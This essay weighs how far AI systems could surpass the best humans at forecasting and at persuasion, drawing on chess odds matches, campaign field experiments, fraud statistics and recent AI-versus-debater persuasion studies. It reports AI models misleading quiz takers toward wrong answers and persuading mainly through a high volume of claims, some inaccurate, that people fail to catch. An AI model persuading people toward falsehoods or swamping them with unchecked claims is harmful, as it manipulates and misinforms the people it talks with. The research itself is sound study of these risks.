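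A more basic problem with the second anchor is that it assumes forecasting has exactly one more improvement of Samotsvety's size left. Samotsvety got ahead because a growing community of forecasters had more talent to pick from and better tools. We can't tell from that history whether the next improvement will be half as large or whether there will be five more.

### What 54% means

To make the scores easier to interpret, Alexander imagines an event that a prediction market gives a 50% chance and that later happens. He estimates that AI systems at his three ceilings would, on average, have given it chances of 54%, 56% and 62%.

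An average of 54% takes a lot of skill, even though it is only slightly above 50%. Suppose the market puts many questions at 50%, and a well-calibrated forecaster puts half of them at 64% and the other half at 36%. Of the events that happen, 64% are ones she put at 64% and the rest are ones she put at 36%, so her average forecast for those events is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. On the questions she puts at 64%, she could buy contracts worth 64 cents for 50 cents.

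| Ceiling | Average forecast when the event happens | Typical forecasts | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

The last two columns assume perfect calibration and apply only to questions on which the market is evenly split. Even at the lowest ceiling, a forecaster could be right to disagree with the market by 14 percentage points on such questions.

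### How far chess can be a guide

Recent matches support Alexander's figure for chess, at least when the humans have plenty of time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where 19 strong players competed for cash prizes against Leela, an open-source chess program. Leela started with pieces missing and played fast, while the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. In 31 games without one of its rooks, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

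The project estimates that at this speed Leela without a knight would be an even match for a player rated about 2,600, and Leela without a rook would be an even match for one rated about 2,400. The project values the knight at about three pawns and the rook at about four. The world's best players are rated around 2,800, so they should beat Leela when it starts without a knight, and a limit of 2.4 pawns for them is plausible.

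At fast speeds the gap is much wider. The Spectator's *Man and Machine* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 to a version of Leela that started each game without a knight. In blitz games against players from the world's top 50, Leela without a rook won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that online results may overstate the program's strength somewhat, because people who keep winning get bored and stop, and others copy its fast pace and play worse. But the gap clearly depends on how much time the players have, and Alexander's anchor would have been higher if he had used blitz.

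The conversion from pawns to skill is also doubtful. Leela's two estimates imply that one pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so three pawns are worth about 600. If the world champion is about 300 points above an average grandmaster, that is twice the gap between them rather than three times, and the anchor falls from 85 to about 73.

These handicaps also don't measure the distance to perfect play. A program that starts without a rook has a lost position, so it can win only if the human makes mistakes, and its developers tune it to provoke them. According to Lichess, the site that hosts the games, Leela avoids exchanging pieces even when that objectively worsens its position, and steers towards unusual pawn structures that people don't know. Someone forecasting an election has no opponent to confuse in this way.

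Some of Alexander's draft readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well, since a program can play itself millions of times. He accepts this but says it doesn't matter, because he is asking how close top humans come to the best possible play, not how easily AI can learn it. That answers the objection, but the most important difference from forecasting here is that chess has no dice or hidden information, so a perfect player would never lose points to chance. A perfect forecaster would still lose some, and the anchor is meant to estimate how many.

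The method can produce impossible answers. Alexander reports that Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, estimated that perfect chess might be three to five pawns better than human grandmasters, but couldn't explain why in a way that made sense to him. If we use five pawns instead of three and change nothing else, the formula puts the forecasting ceiling at 110, which is better than perfect. The chess anchor should therefore count for very little, though it does show that the best humans can study a field for centuries and still be far from its limit.

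### Sotala's argument from human expertise

Kaj Sotala reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He accepted that prediction has limits but saw no reason why humans should be close to them. He drew on research finding that people become experts by building accurate mental models through practice with good feedback. Weather forecasters get this kind of practice because they face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts have much less chance to improve, since each problem is new and they may never find out whether they were right.

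The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had drawn the opposite lesson, arguing that experts fail at long-term political forecasting because the task is impossible. They asked how anyone could have foreseen what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Sotala replied that predictability depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory and instruments.

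He then cited Klein's claim that people's mental simulations are usually limited to about three causes and six steps. One of Klein's experts used just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after communism, though he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he thought the government would be more ruthless about closing factories. Less expert people considered only two of the three factors and didn't simulate anything. Sotala reasoned that if one more factor helps that much, an AI that could track thousands might do far better. He also cited Tetlock and Gardner's finding that rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 5% made them less accurate, which suggests that weighing many small considerations improves forecasts.

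The Polish example is a single case, and the evidence from larger datasets mostly points the other way. Goel and colleagues got nearly all the predictive power they found in sport and film from two or three numbers. In the Fragile Families Challenge, thousands of facts about each child added little to four well-chosen ones. Considering more causes also gives a forecaster more chances to get one wrong. Sotala treats the superforecasters' large lead over other people as a sign of what better mental simulation can do, but Satopää and colleagues later attributed half of that lead to less noise and only 17% to more information.

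Sotala's argument about feedback is stronger. Human analysts see too few resolved questions in a career to learn well from them, while developers can test an AI on thousands of past ones. If poor feedback limits people, their long plateau is weak evidence of where the ceiling is. Sotala doesn't estimate how much an AI could gain from better feedback.

### The range that survives

Without the chess comparison, the anchors put the best possible forecaster about 3 to 15 points above the best human team. The low end assumes a gain the size of the one in football, for a team whose true score is 50. The high end assumes that Samotsvety's own record is accurate and that the best possible AI would lead the best humans by as much as Samotsvety claims to lead the professionals. Across this range, the AI would beat a prediction market by at most about 0.03 Brier points on evenly split questions.

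This range is a guess about the size of the next gain, and the ceiling could still be 85. The range also averages over very different questions. The ceiling for football may be barely above the betting market, but it could be much higher for a question that depends on research nobody has had time to do.

There is some evidence that the gain is above zero, since the AIA Forecaster's developers improved on market prices by combining them with its predictions. But nobody has yet shown a lead over markets as large as Alexander's lowest anchor implies. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for its market questions, and it had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of them had done worse than the price and that, after allowing for the number tested, none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

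Correcting for 527 tests can hide a small advantage, but Alexander's lowest ceiling implies an advantage that would be fairly easy to detect. A forecaster who beat evenly split markets by 0.02 would need only about 370 independent questions to show it, according to the sample-size formula used for the Metaculus Cup.

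## How much human persuaders move people in field and survey experiments

To judge whether anyone could persuade much better than the best humans, we need to know how well human persuaders do. Much of the best evidence comes from American election campaigns, which spend heavily on persuasion and sometimes let political scientists measure the results. Field experiments test persuasion in ordinary life, such as when a canvasser talks to a voter on her doorstep. In survey experiments, people see a message and answer questions right afterwards.

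### Election campaigns

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months before the election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800.

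Those canvassing experiments were too small to detect modest effects, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. It first invited voters to take online surveys on many subjects, which made voters less likely to connect the surveys with the canvassing. Its canvassers then talked about the candidates to randomly chosen voters and gave the others a placebo message. The researchers compared only people who had answered the door, so people who never heard the message couldn't dilute the effect. In the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the Working America experiments found no effect on average.

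Working America's canvassers persuaded people in other circumstances. In a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In Ohio in late August 2016, they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points. But the Ohio gain was gone by election day, and the same programme had no immediate effect when it ran closer to the election.

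Kalla and Broockman think this happens because voters near a general election have already heard the arguments they care about and most can use party labels to decide how to vote. Voters can't rely on those labels in primaries and ballot measures, and campaign contact shifted votes on ballot measures by about 3 points on average. Campaigns can also occasionally find voters they can still persuade. The Scholars Strategy Network (2017), which publishes summaries of academic research, reports that Working America used its early experiments to choose whom to visit and gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state. That estimate relies on a weaker method than the randomised experiments.

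Advertising has similarly small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch real campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

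An average near zero could hide large effects that cancel out, for example if an advertisement won over Democrats and repelled Republicans. Coppock and colleagues tested whether effects differed by party, state, timing, sponsor and tone, and found little variation. They did not measure personality or interest in politics, so they could not rule out large effects for some combinations of message and audience.

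### Ten-minute conversations

A more personal approach has had larger and longer-lasting effects. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested door-to-door conversations of about ten minutes between Miami voters and volunteers or staff from two gay and transgender rights organisations. The canvassers asked voters to describe a time when people had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether transgender people's experiences were similar. A control group talked about recycling.

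The 501 people who came to the door took follow-up surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. The conversations raised average warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. By comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The people who had talked about prejudice were still more accepting three months later.

The effect on policy views was less clear. The first two follow-up surveys found no difference in support for a law against discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the control group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the next survey. The treated group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale, and most of that difference remained after both groups watched an advertisement attacking such laws.

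*Science* had published a similar canvassing study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, but retracted it in May 2015. PBS reported that LaCour denied the accusations against him but said he couldn't produce the original data. The Miami experiment was therefore an important test of whether the method worked at all.

The method still worked, though less well, in three more experiments that the same two researchers published in 2020. These tested attitudes to immigrants and transgender people among 6,869 voters. The effects lasted at least four months but averaged only 0.08 standard deviations, or 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Both first-time and experienced canvassers had been effective in Miami, so the method doesn't seem to need exceptional talent. How much an exceptional persuader could add is unknown.

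### Persuasion rates

Effects in percentage points are hard to compare, because some messages reach few people and some audiences already agree. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, adjusted for both by calculating a persuasion rate, the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who received the message and weren't already going to do what it asked:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

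Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that did what the persuader wanted, and e_T and e_C are the shares that received the message. The last term, y₀, is the share that would have done it without any message, and y_C is usually used as an estimate of it.

In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, canvassers urged people to vote. Turnout was 47.2% in the group they tried to visit and 44.8% in the control group, a difference of 2.4 points. The canvassers reached only 27.9% of the people on their list, so the effect on those they reached was 2.4/0.279, or about 8.6 points. Without canvassing, 55.2% of people would not have voted, so the persuasion rate was 8.6/0.552, or 15.6%.

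The table gives some of the other rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated.

| Attempt | Desired behaviour | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| One to three mailed cards, New Haven | Voting | 1.0% |
| Five extra clothing catalogues, infrequent customers | Buying something | 4.2% |
| Fox News on local cable | Voting Republican | 11.6% |
| Fundraising letter, Switzerland | Giving money | 12.2% |
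| The same letter with four free postcards | Giving money | 20.6% |
| Door-to-door fundraising, North Carolina | Giving money | 29.7% |

Personal contact did better than mail in New Haven, and adding postcards raised the Swiss fundraisers' success rate by more than half. But these rates can't be used to rank all persuaders by skill. Getting a supporter to vote is easier than getting her to change parties, and people who received Fox News could watch it for years, while a canvasser had a few minutes with each person.

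The formula also often overstates the true rate, as *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2023) shows. In New Haven, for example, it assumes that people who answered the door were as likely as everyone else to vote without a visit. If 70% of those who answered wouldn't otherwise have voted, the rate falls from 15.6% to about 12%.

### How far the best stands above the average

If professional persuaders were already close to the ceiling, their best messages shouldn't be much better than their typical ones. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers 617 video advertisements that 51 campaign organisations tested on more than 500,000 people through the company Swayable. The archive included every test that met the researchers' criteria, so campaigns couldn't withhold unfavourable results. All the advertisements supported Democrats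 or opposed Republicans.

The next table shows the average effect on vote choice and the standard deviation of the true effects, after removing variation due to chance. We calculated the last column assuming the true effects follow a bell curve.

| Elections | Average effect (points) | Standard deviation of true effects | Expected true effect of the best advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.3 | 1.5 | 6.2 |
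| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

By this estimate, the best advertisement was two to three times as persuasive as the average one. Part of the difference may come from the elections, since it's easier to change opinions of an unknown candidate. People answered right after watching, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside a survey.

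Nobody seems able to pick the best advertisements in advance. Hewitt and colleagues tested popular theories about tone, emotion, facts and choice of speaker, and found that none reliably predicted success. Features that worked in 2018 failed in 2020. A persuader who could recognise the best existing advertisements without testing them could therefore double the average effect without writing better ones. This would add about one percentage point in the presidential race.

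### Why the best result is usually too good

The best result among many tested messages is usually due partly to luck, as is the top score in a forecasting contest. Suppose a campaign tests 100 advertisements, each with a true effect of 1 point, and chance typically moves each result by 2 points. The best one will appear to have an effect of about 6 points.

If the advertisements really do differ, a better estimate pulls each result back towards the average:

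expected true effect = average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (measured effect − average)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and s is the typical size of the luck in one test. Take the 2020 races below president, where the average was 1.2 and τ was 0.5, and suppose that s is 1. An advertisement that measures 4.2 points then has an expected true effect of 1.2 + 0.2 × 3, or 1.8 points. Most of its apparent advantage was luck.

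Coppock and colleagues similarly note that if journals had published only their statistically significant results, readers would have seen a handful of dramatic effects and might have invented theories to explain them. The largest favourable estimated effect was 0.432 points on the five-point scale, according to the corrected figures in *Errata*. But the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of only 0.07 points, so an advertisement two standard deviations above average would have had an effect of about 0.19 points.

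Small experiments are even less reliable. The largest estimate in Kalla and Broockman's collection is 42 points, from a primary in which the candidate knocked on doors. Its 95% interval runs from 5 to 80 points. Meeting the candidate may well be unusually persuasive, but the interval is too wide to show whether it is ten times as persuasive as meeting an ordinary canvasser or only slightly more so.

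### Persuading people to harm themselves

None of these experiments asked people to give up much. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction is about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Researchers can't ethically try to persuade people to hand over their savings, so the evidence on this kind of persuasion comes mostly from individual cases and official figures.

In an extreme case from 2023, Shan Hanes, the chief executive of a small bank in Kansas, sent $47 million of the bank's money to criminals who had convinced him that he was investing in cryptocurrency. He also lost money from his church and his daughter's college fund. The bank failed, and a judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison. Hanes understood finance and had a lot to lose, so neither expertise nor high stakes reliably protects people.

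But he presumably expected to make a profit. Fraudsters usually persuade people of something false, and the victims then act in what they believe is their own interest rather than knowingly accepting a loss. Fraud is therefore weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction if it covers only knowing self-sacrifice. If the prediction also covers this kind of deception, humans have already shown that very large effects are possible.

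Cases like this don't show how often such persuasion works. The US Federal Trade Commission received 2.6 million fraud reports for 2024, with losses of more than $12.5 billion. People said they had lost money in 38% of the reports, or about a million. The 38% isn't a persuasion rate, because someone who deletes a suspicious message seldom reports it. A million victims would be a success rate of 10% if fraudsters had approached 10 million people, and 0.5% if they had approached 200 million. Nobody knows how many people they approached, and many victims never report their losses.

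A low success rate wouldn't prove that fraudsters are unpersuasive. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why some of them send absurd stories about Nigerian fortunes. Each reply takes the fraudster hours of work, so he wants sceptical people to drop out at once. A more believable email would attract more replies, but many of those people would become suspicious before they paid.

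High-control groups, which demand obedience and often cut members off from outsiders, pose the same problem. More than 900 people died at Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana, in 1978. Many were children, and armed guards surrounded the adults, so the death toll doesn't measure persuasion alone. It also omits people who had joined the group but left earlier.

The sociologist Eileen Barker had a better sample of about 1,000 people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church, or "Moonies", in Britain in 1979. About 90% had no further involvement, 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Even these figures probably overstate how well the church could persuade the general public, because everyone at the workshops had already agreed to come.

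High-pressure selling can get money from people without changing their minds. DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier tested this with a door-to-door charity campaign near Chicago. Some households got a flyer announcing the visit, with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed. The flyer cut giving by 28 to 42%, mostly by reducing small donations. Many people had apparently given because refusing a fundraiser face to face was unpleasant.

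### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than such stories suggest. He reasons that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, natural selection would have favored those who ignored what they heard, and human communication would have died out. He concludes that people must have evolved ways to filter out harmful messages.

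These filters, which he calls "open vigilance", check whether a claim fits what the listener already believes, whether the speaker offers good reasons, and whether she is competent and cares about the listener's interests. When in doubt, people usually reject the message. Mercier points out that propaganda and election campaigns mostly fail unless they repeat what people already think. He adds that people often profess false beliefs without acting on them. In 2016, many Americans said they believed a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child abuse ring, but few acted on it, though one man went there with a rifle.

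If Mercier is right, lying more skillfully would help a persuader little, but better arguments could still help a lot because people accept good reasons. His theory therefore gives more reason to expect a low limit on persuading people to harm themselves than on persuasion in general.

The evolutionary argument shows only that listening to others is beneficial on average. A few people could still lose everything, and people's filters could fail in unfamiliar conditions. Our ancestors mostly dealt with people they knew, but a modern fraudster can invent a government agency, forge its letters and disappear.

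The strongest evidence against Mercier may be an experiment that Lei Yu and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, because it counted everyone approached. They posed as a fictitious government agency and contacted 644 older Americans by mail, email and phone to warn them about their Social Security and Medicare accounts. About 69% didn't engage, 15% engaged but raised doubts, and 16% engaged without showing any suspicion.

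One in six participants fell for a single scripted approach, which suggests the filters are far from reliable. The rate would presumably be lower for younger people and larger requests, since the participants were mostly in their eighties, some had dementia, and nobody asked them to send their savings. But a real criminal could raise the rate by spending weeks winning someone's trust.

### Weak messages, resistant audiences and little exposure

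Persuasion can have a small average effect because the message is weak, because few people in the audience could be moved by any message, or because few people receive it. A simple formula separates these causes:

effect = share reached × share who could be persuaded × share of those whom the message persuades

Suppose a campaign reaches 30% of voters, 10% of them could change their minds, and its message persuades 20% of those. The effect is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.6 percentage points. A perfect message, which persuades everyone it reaches who could change their mind, would raise the effect to 3 points. Spending more money or time to reach every voter with the original message would raise it to 2 points without a better persuader.

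Lack of exposure doesn't explain most of the small effects in this section. Kalla and Broockman found no effect even among voters who had spoken to a canvasser, and in Coppock and colleagues' experiments, more than 90% of the people assigned to watch campaign advertisements remembered seeing one. But these experiments measured the effect of one more conversation or advertisement. A whole campaign could have a larger effect if the small gains add up and its opponents don't cancel them out.

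Weak effects are due more to resistant audiences than to unskilled persuaders. In Ohio, the canvassers' effect disappeared as the election approached, probably because fewer voters were still open to persuasion rather than because the canvassers had become less skilled.

There is also clear evidence that messages matter. One of the 2020 follow-ups to the Miami experiment compared conversations in which canvassers and voters exchanged personal stories with otherwise similar ones in which canvassers used only arguments. Only the conversations with stories had a detectable effect. Someone who had seen only the results for arguments might have concluded that the voters were impossible to persuade.

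This makes the ceiling difficult to measure. An audience that has resisted every message so far might still be persuaded by the next one. The case for a ceiling would be stronger if very different persuaders all had the same small effect on the same audience. The presidential advertisements in Hewitt and colleagues' archive come fairly close to meeting that test, since their true effects varied by only about 0.3 points around the average. But they were all short videos from one side of American politics, so they are weak evidence about what a better persuader could do in a long conversation.

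## AI systems against expert human persuaders

A persuader can answer objections in a conversation but not in an advertisement. Since 2025, several research teams have randomly assigned people to talk with either an AI system or another person and measured which partner changed more minds.

### Contests with lay people

The early contests pitted AI against ordinary people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person argued for or against a proposition, such as requiring school uniforms, and rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale before and after the debate. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's age, gender, education, political affiliation and a few similar facts.

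With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. Odds of 1.81 to 1 are a 64% chance, so GPT-4 did better about 64% of the time when the two weren't equally persuasive. Without the facts, its lead was small enough to be due to chance. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07), because *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error. The original paper had concluded that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive.

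The human opponents set a low standard, since people who debated them tended to become more convinced of the side they themselves had to argue. GPT-4 was also handicapped by instructions that limited it to one or two sentences at each stage.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, which gave them a reason to try harder. Quiz takers were paid for correct answers. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuaders had to promote the wrong one about half the time. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer on 67.5% of questions when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and on 59.9% when the persuader was human.

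The results for persuasion toward wrong answers are more interesting, because wrong answers cost quiz takers money. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. The human persuaders misled about 11% of those who would otherwise have been right, and Claude about 22%, by the persuasion-rate formula that DellaVigna and Gentzkow used for election campaigns. But like most fraud victims, the quiz takers didn't knowingly act against their own interest, because they thought they were choosing the correct answer.

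Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude agreed with Claude less often afterwards, but the same experience with a human persuader made no difference. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the earlier experiment, but it was better at promoting wrong answers.

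*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier comparisons and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations). But results varied with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation, so the average is a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do.

### Five groups of human persuaders

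Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger human opponents. Their four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes.

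The table shows who the persuaders were and how far they moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Selection | Preparation | Pay | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people (132) | Representative sample of UK online workers | None | £12 an hour | 4.7 |
| Selected lay people (87) | Top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round tournament | 3 hours of practice | £24 an hour, plus about £8 a conversation | 7.2 |
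| Professional canvassers (19) | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | Issues sent 7 days ahead | £140 an hour | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition | 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | Elite debaters who returned | About 8 more hours, with coaching | £30 an hour, plus about £10 a conversation | 9.7 |
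| AI | Several leading models | Instructions to persuade with information | None | About 13.9 |

The four best performers in every human group except the random lay people also won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten policy positions, so they could pick those they expected to argue best.

Elite debaters had a persuasive effect about 1 point larger than that of the best lay people. The AI's lead over the debaters was at least four times as large. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

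The AI's lead over the uncoached debaters is 6.0 points in a statistical model that compares them only with the AI in their own experiment. The lead is 4.6 points in a model that compares them with the AI's average effect across three experiments, estimated at about 12.9 points. The first comparison is fairer because the researchers randomly assigned people within each experiment, not between experiments.

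The coaching gave the debaters an unusually good chance to catch up. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their own conversations had changed the persuadee's opinion, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but they became only about 1 point more persuasive, a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

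### Message length and speed

The AI wrote more than five times as much per reply as the debaters and answered almost instantly. To test whether length and speed explained its lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages about as long as the debaters'.

The models didn't keep to word limits reliably, so the researchers reset the target length each day:

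target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, p is the share of conversations they had already collected, and M is the average length so far. If they wanted 51 words and the first half of the conversations averaged 61, the target for the rest would be (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5, or 41 words. The final average was 55 words.

The restrictions on length and speed cut the AI's effect by 4.2 points, leaving it tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's lead therefore came from how much it could write in the time available. Because the test changed length and speed together, we can't tell which mattered more.

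The rules also slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The debaters wrote only about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. The ban on pasting kept AI-written text out of the human messages, but a real campaign worker can paste from a file of ready-made paragraphs.

This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which allows trained humans to use simple automated tools. A file of prepared answers is a very simple tool. Debaters with 16 hours of research could have filled one with their best facts on all ten issues, which might have narrowed the gap.

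### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's longer messages worked because they contained more facts. The unrestricted AI averaged about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The claims didn't have to be true. The number of accurate claims accounted for less of the variation (75%) than the total number of claims did. Persuadees also seemed unable to spot the false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with persuadees' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

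This is some evidence against Mercier's theory that people have evolved effective filters against bad information. The filters may work better when people have something to lose, and the people being persuaded here had no personal stake in checking an unfamiliar statistic about a policy. But voters often have no personal stake in checking such claims either.

Restricting the AI also lowered persuadees' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were, each by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them fell by about half as much. This fits the idea that the AI persuaded people mainly through the information it gave them.

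But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, so they still made fewer than five. The restricted AI made about 12 and only tied with them. The debaters must therefore have made more persuasive claims on average or persuaded people in other ways. In a statistical model of all the conversations, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI when both made the same number of claims, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the debaters are better at choosing what to say, an AI that chose as well and still wrote at its own speed could be more persuasive than any system in the experiment.

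The researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself, so something else about long, fast replies, such as confident language, may have contributed. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's frequent use of words like "completely" and "totally" might explain some of its lead over human persuaders. In the later experiments, however, the AI used such words less often than people did and was still more persuasive.

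In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on personal stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, although stories had been essential in one doorstep canvassing experiment.

### Could any person match the AI?

A group's average could hide one exceptional persuader, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person, with two estimates for each returning debater, one before coaching and one after. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's effect.

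These estimates allow for luck by pulling each person's result towards the group average, which would also make an exceptional persuader look more ordinary. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 results were significantly better than the AI's at the 5% level. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16.

If the debaters' true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the figure the researchers used, fewer than one debater in a billion would be as persuasive as the AI. A lead of 4.6 points is about 6.5 standard deviations, and a lead of 6.0 points is about 8.5.

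That figure greatly overstates the certainty, because nobody measured a spread of 0.7 points among the debaters. The debaters' own data gave an estimate of zero, so the researchers substituted a value pooled from all the groups. The estimate of zero doesn't show that all debaters are equally persuasive, because each had only about 18 conversations. If the results of single conversations vary by about 18 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader, a debater's average will typically be off by about 4 points, which could easily hide real differences of 1 or 2 points between debaters.

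The results for selected lay people suggest the spread could be that large. In the researchers' model, a new member of that group had a 0.09% chance of beating the AI, which implies a spread of about 2 points. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the spread.

| Spread among debaters (points) | Share who would match the AI if it leads by 4.6 | Share if it leads by 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
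| 0.7 | Fewer than 1 in a billion | Fewer than 1 in a billion |
| 1.5 | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 2.0 | About 1 in 90 | About 1 in 700 |

With a spread of 2 points, a sample of 56 debaters might well contain nobody who could match the AI, even though such people existed. The bell curve is also an assumption, and exceptional talent may be more common than it implies.

Competitive debaters may not be the best persuaders, because they learn to impress judges rather than to change a stranger's mind in a private chat. The researchers didn't test experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians. They did test canvassers, who talk to strangers for a living, but the canvassers did no better than the selected lay people.

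### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the persuadees again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. They hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it helps check whether people had really changed their minds. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

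The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). The first number is relevant to someone who wants to change a vote next week, and the second to someone who wants to change public opinion for good. By the second measure, the known room for improvement over the human persuaders is much smaller.

Repeated conversations might make the effect larger or longer-lasting. They could also make people warier, as happened in the quiz when Claude kept promoting wrong answers. The follow-up measured the lasting effect of only one conversation on each issue, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

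### Donations, petitions and purchases

The fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, each persuadee could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

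Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the earlier conversations with canvassers nor those with the AI had a detectable effect on donations.

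Persuading by text may also have removed one of the canvassers' advantages, because closing a chat window is much easier than refusing a fundraiser on the doorstep.

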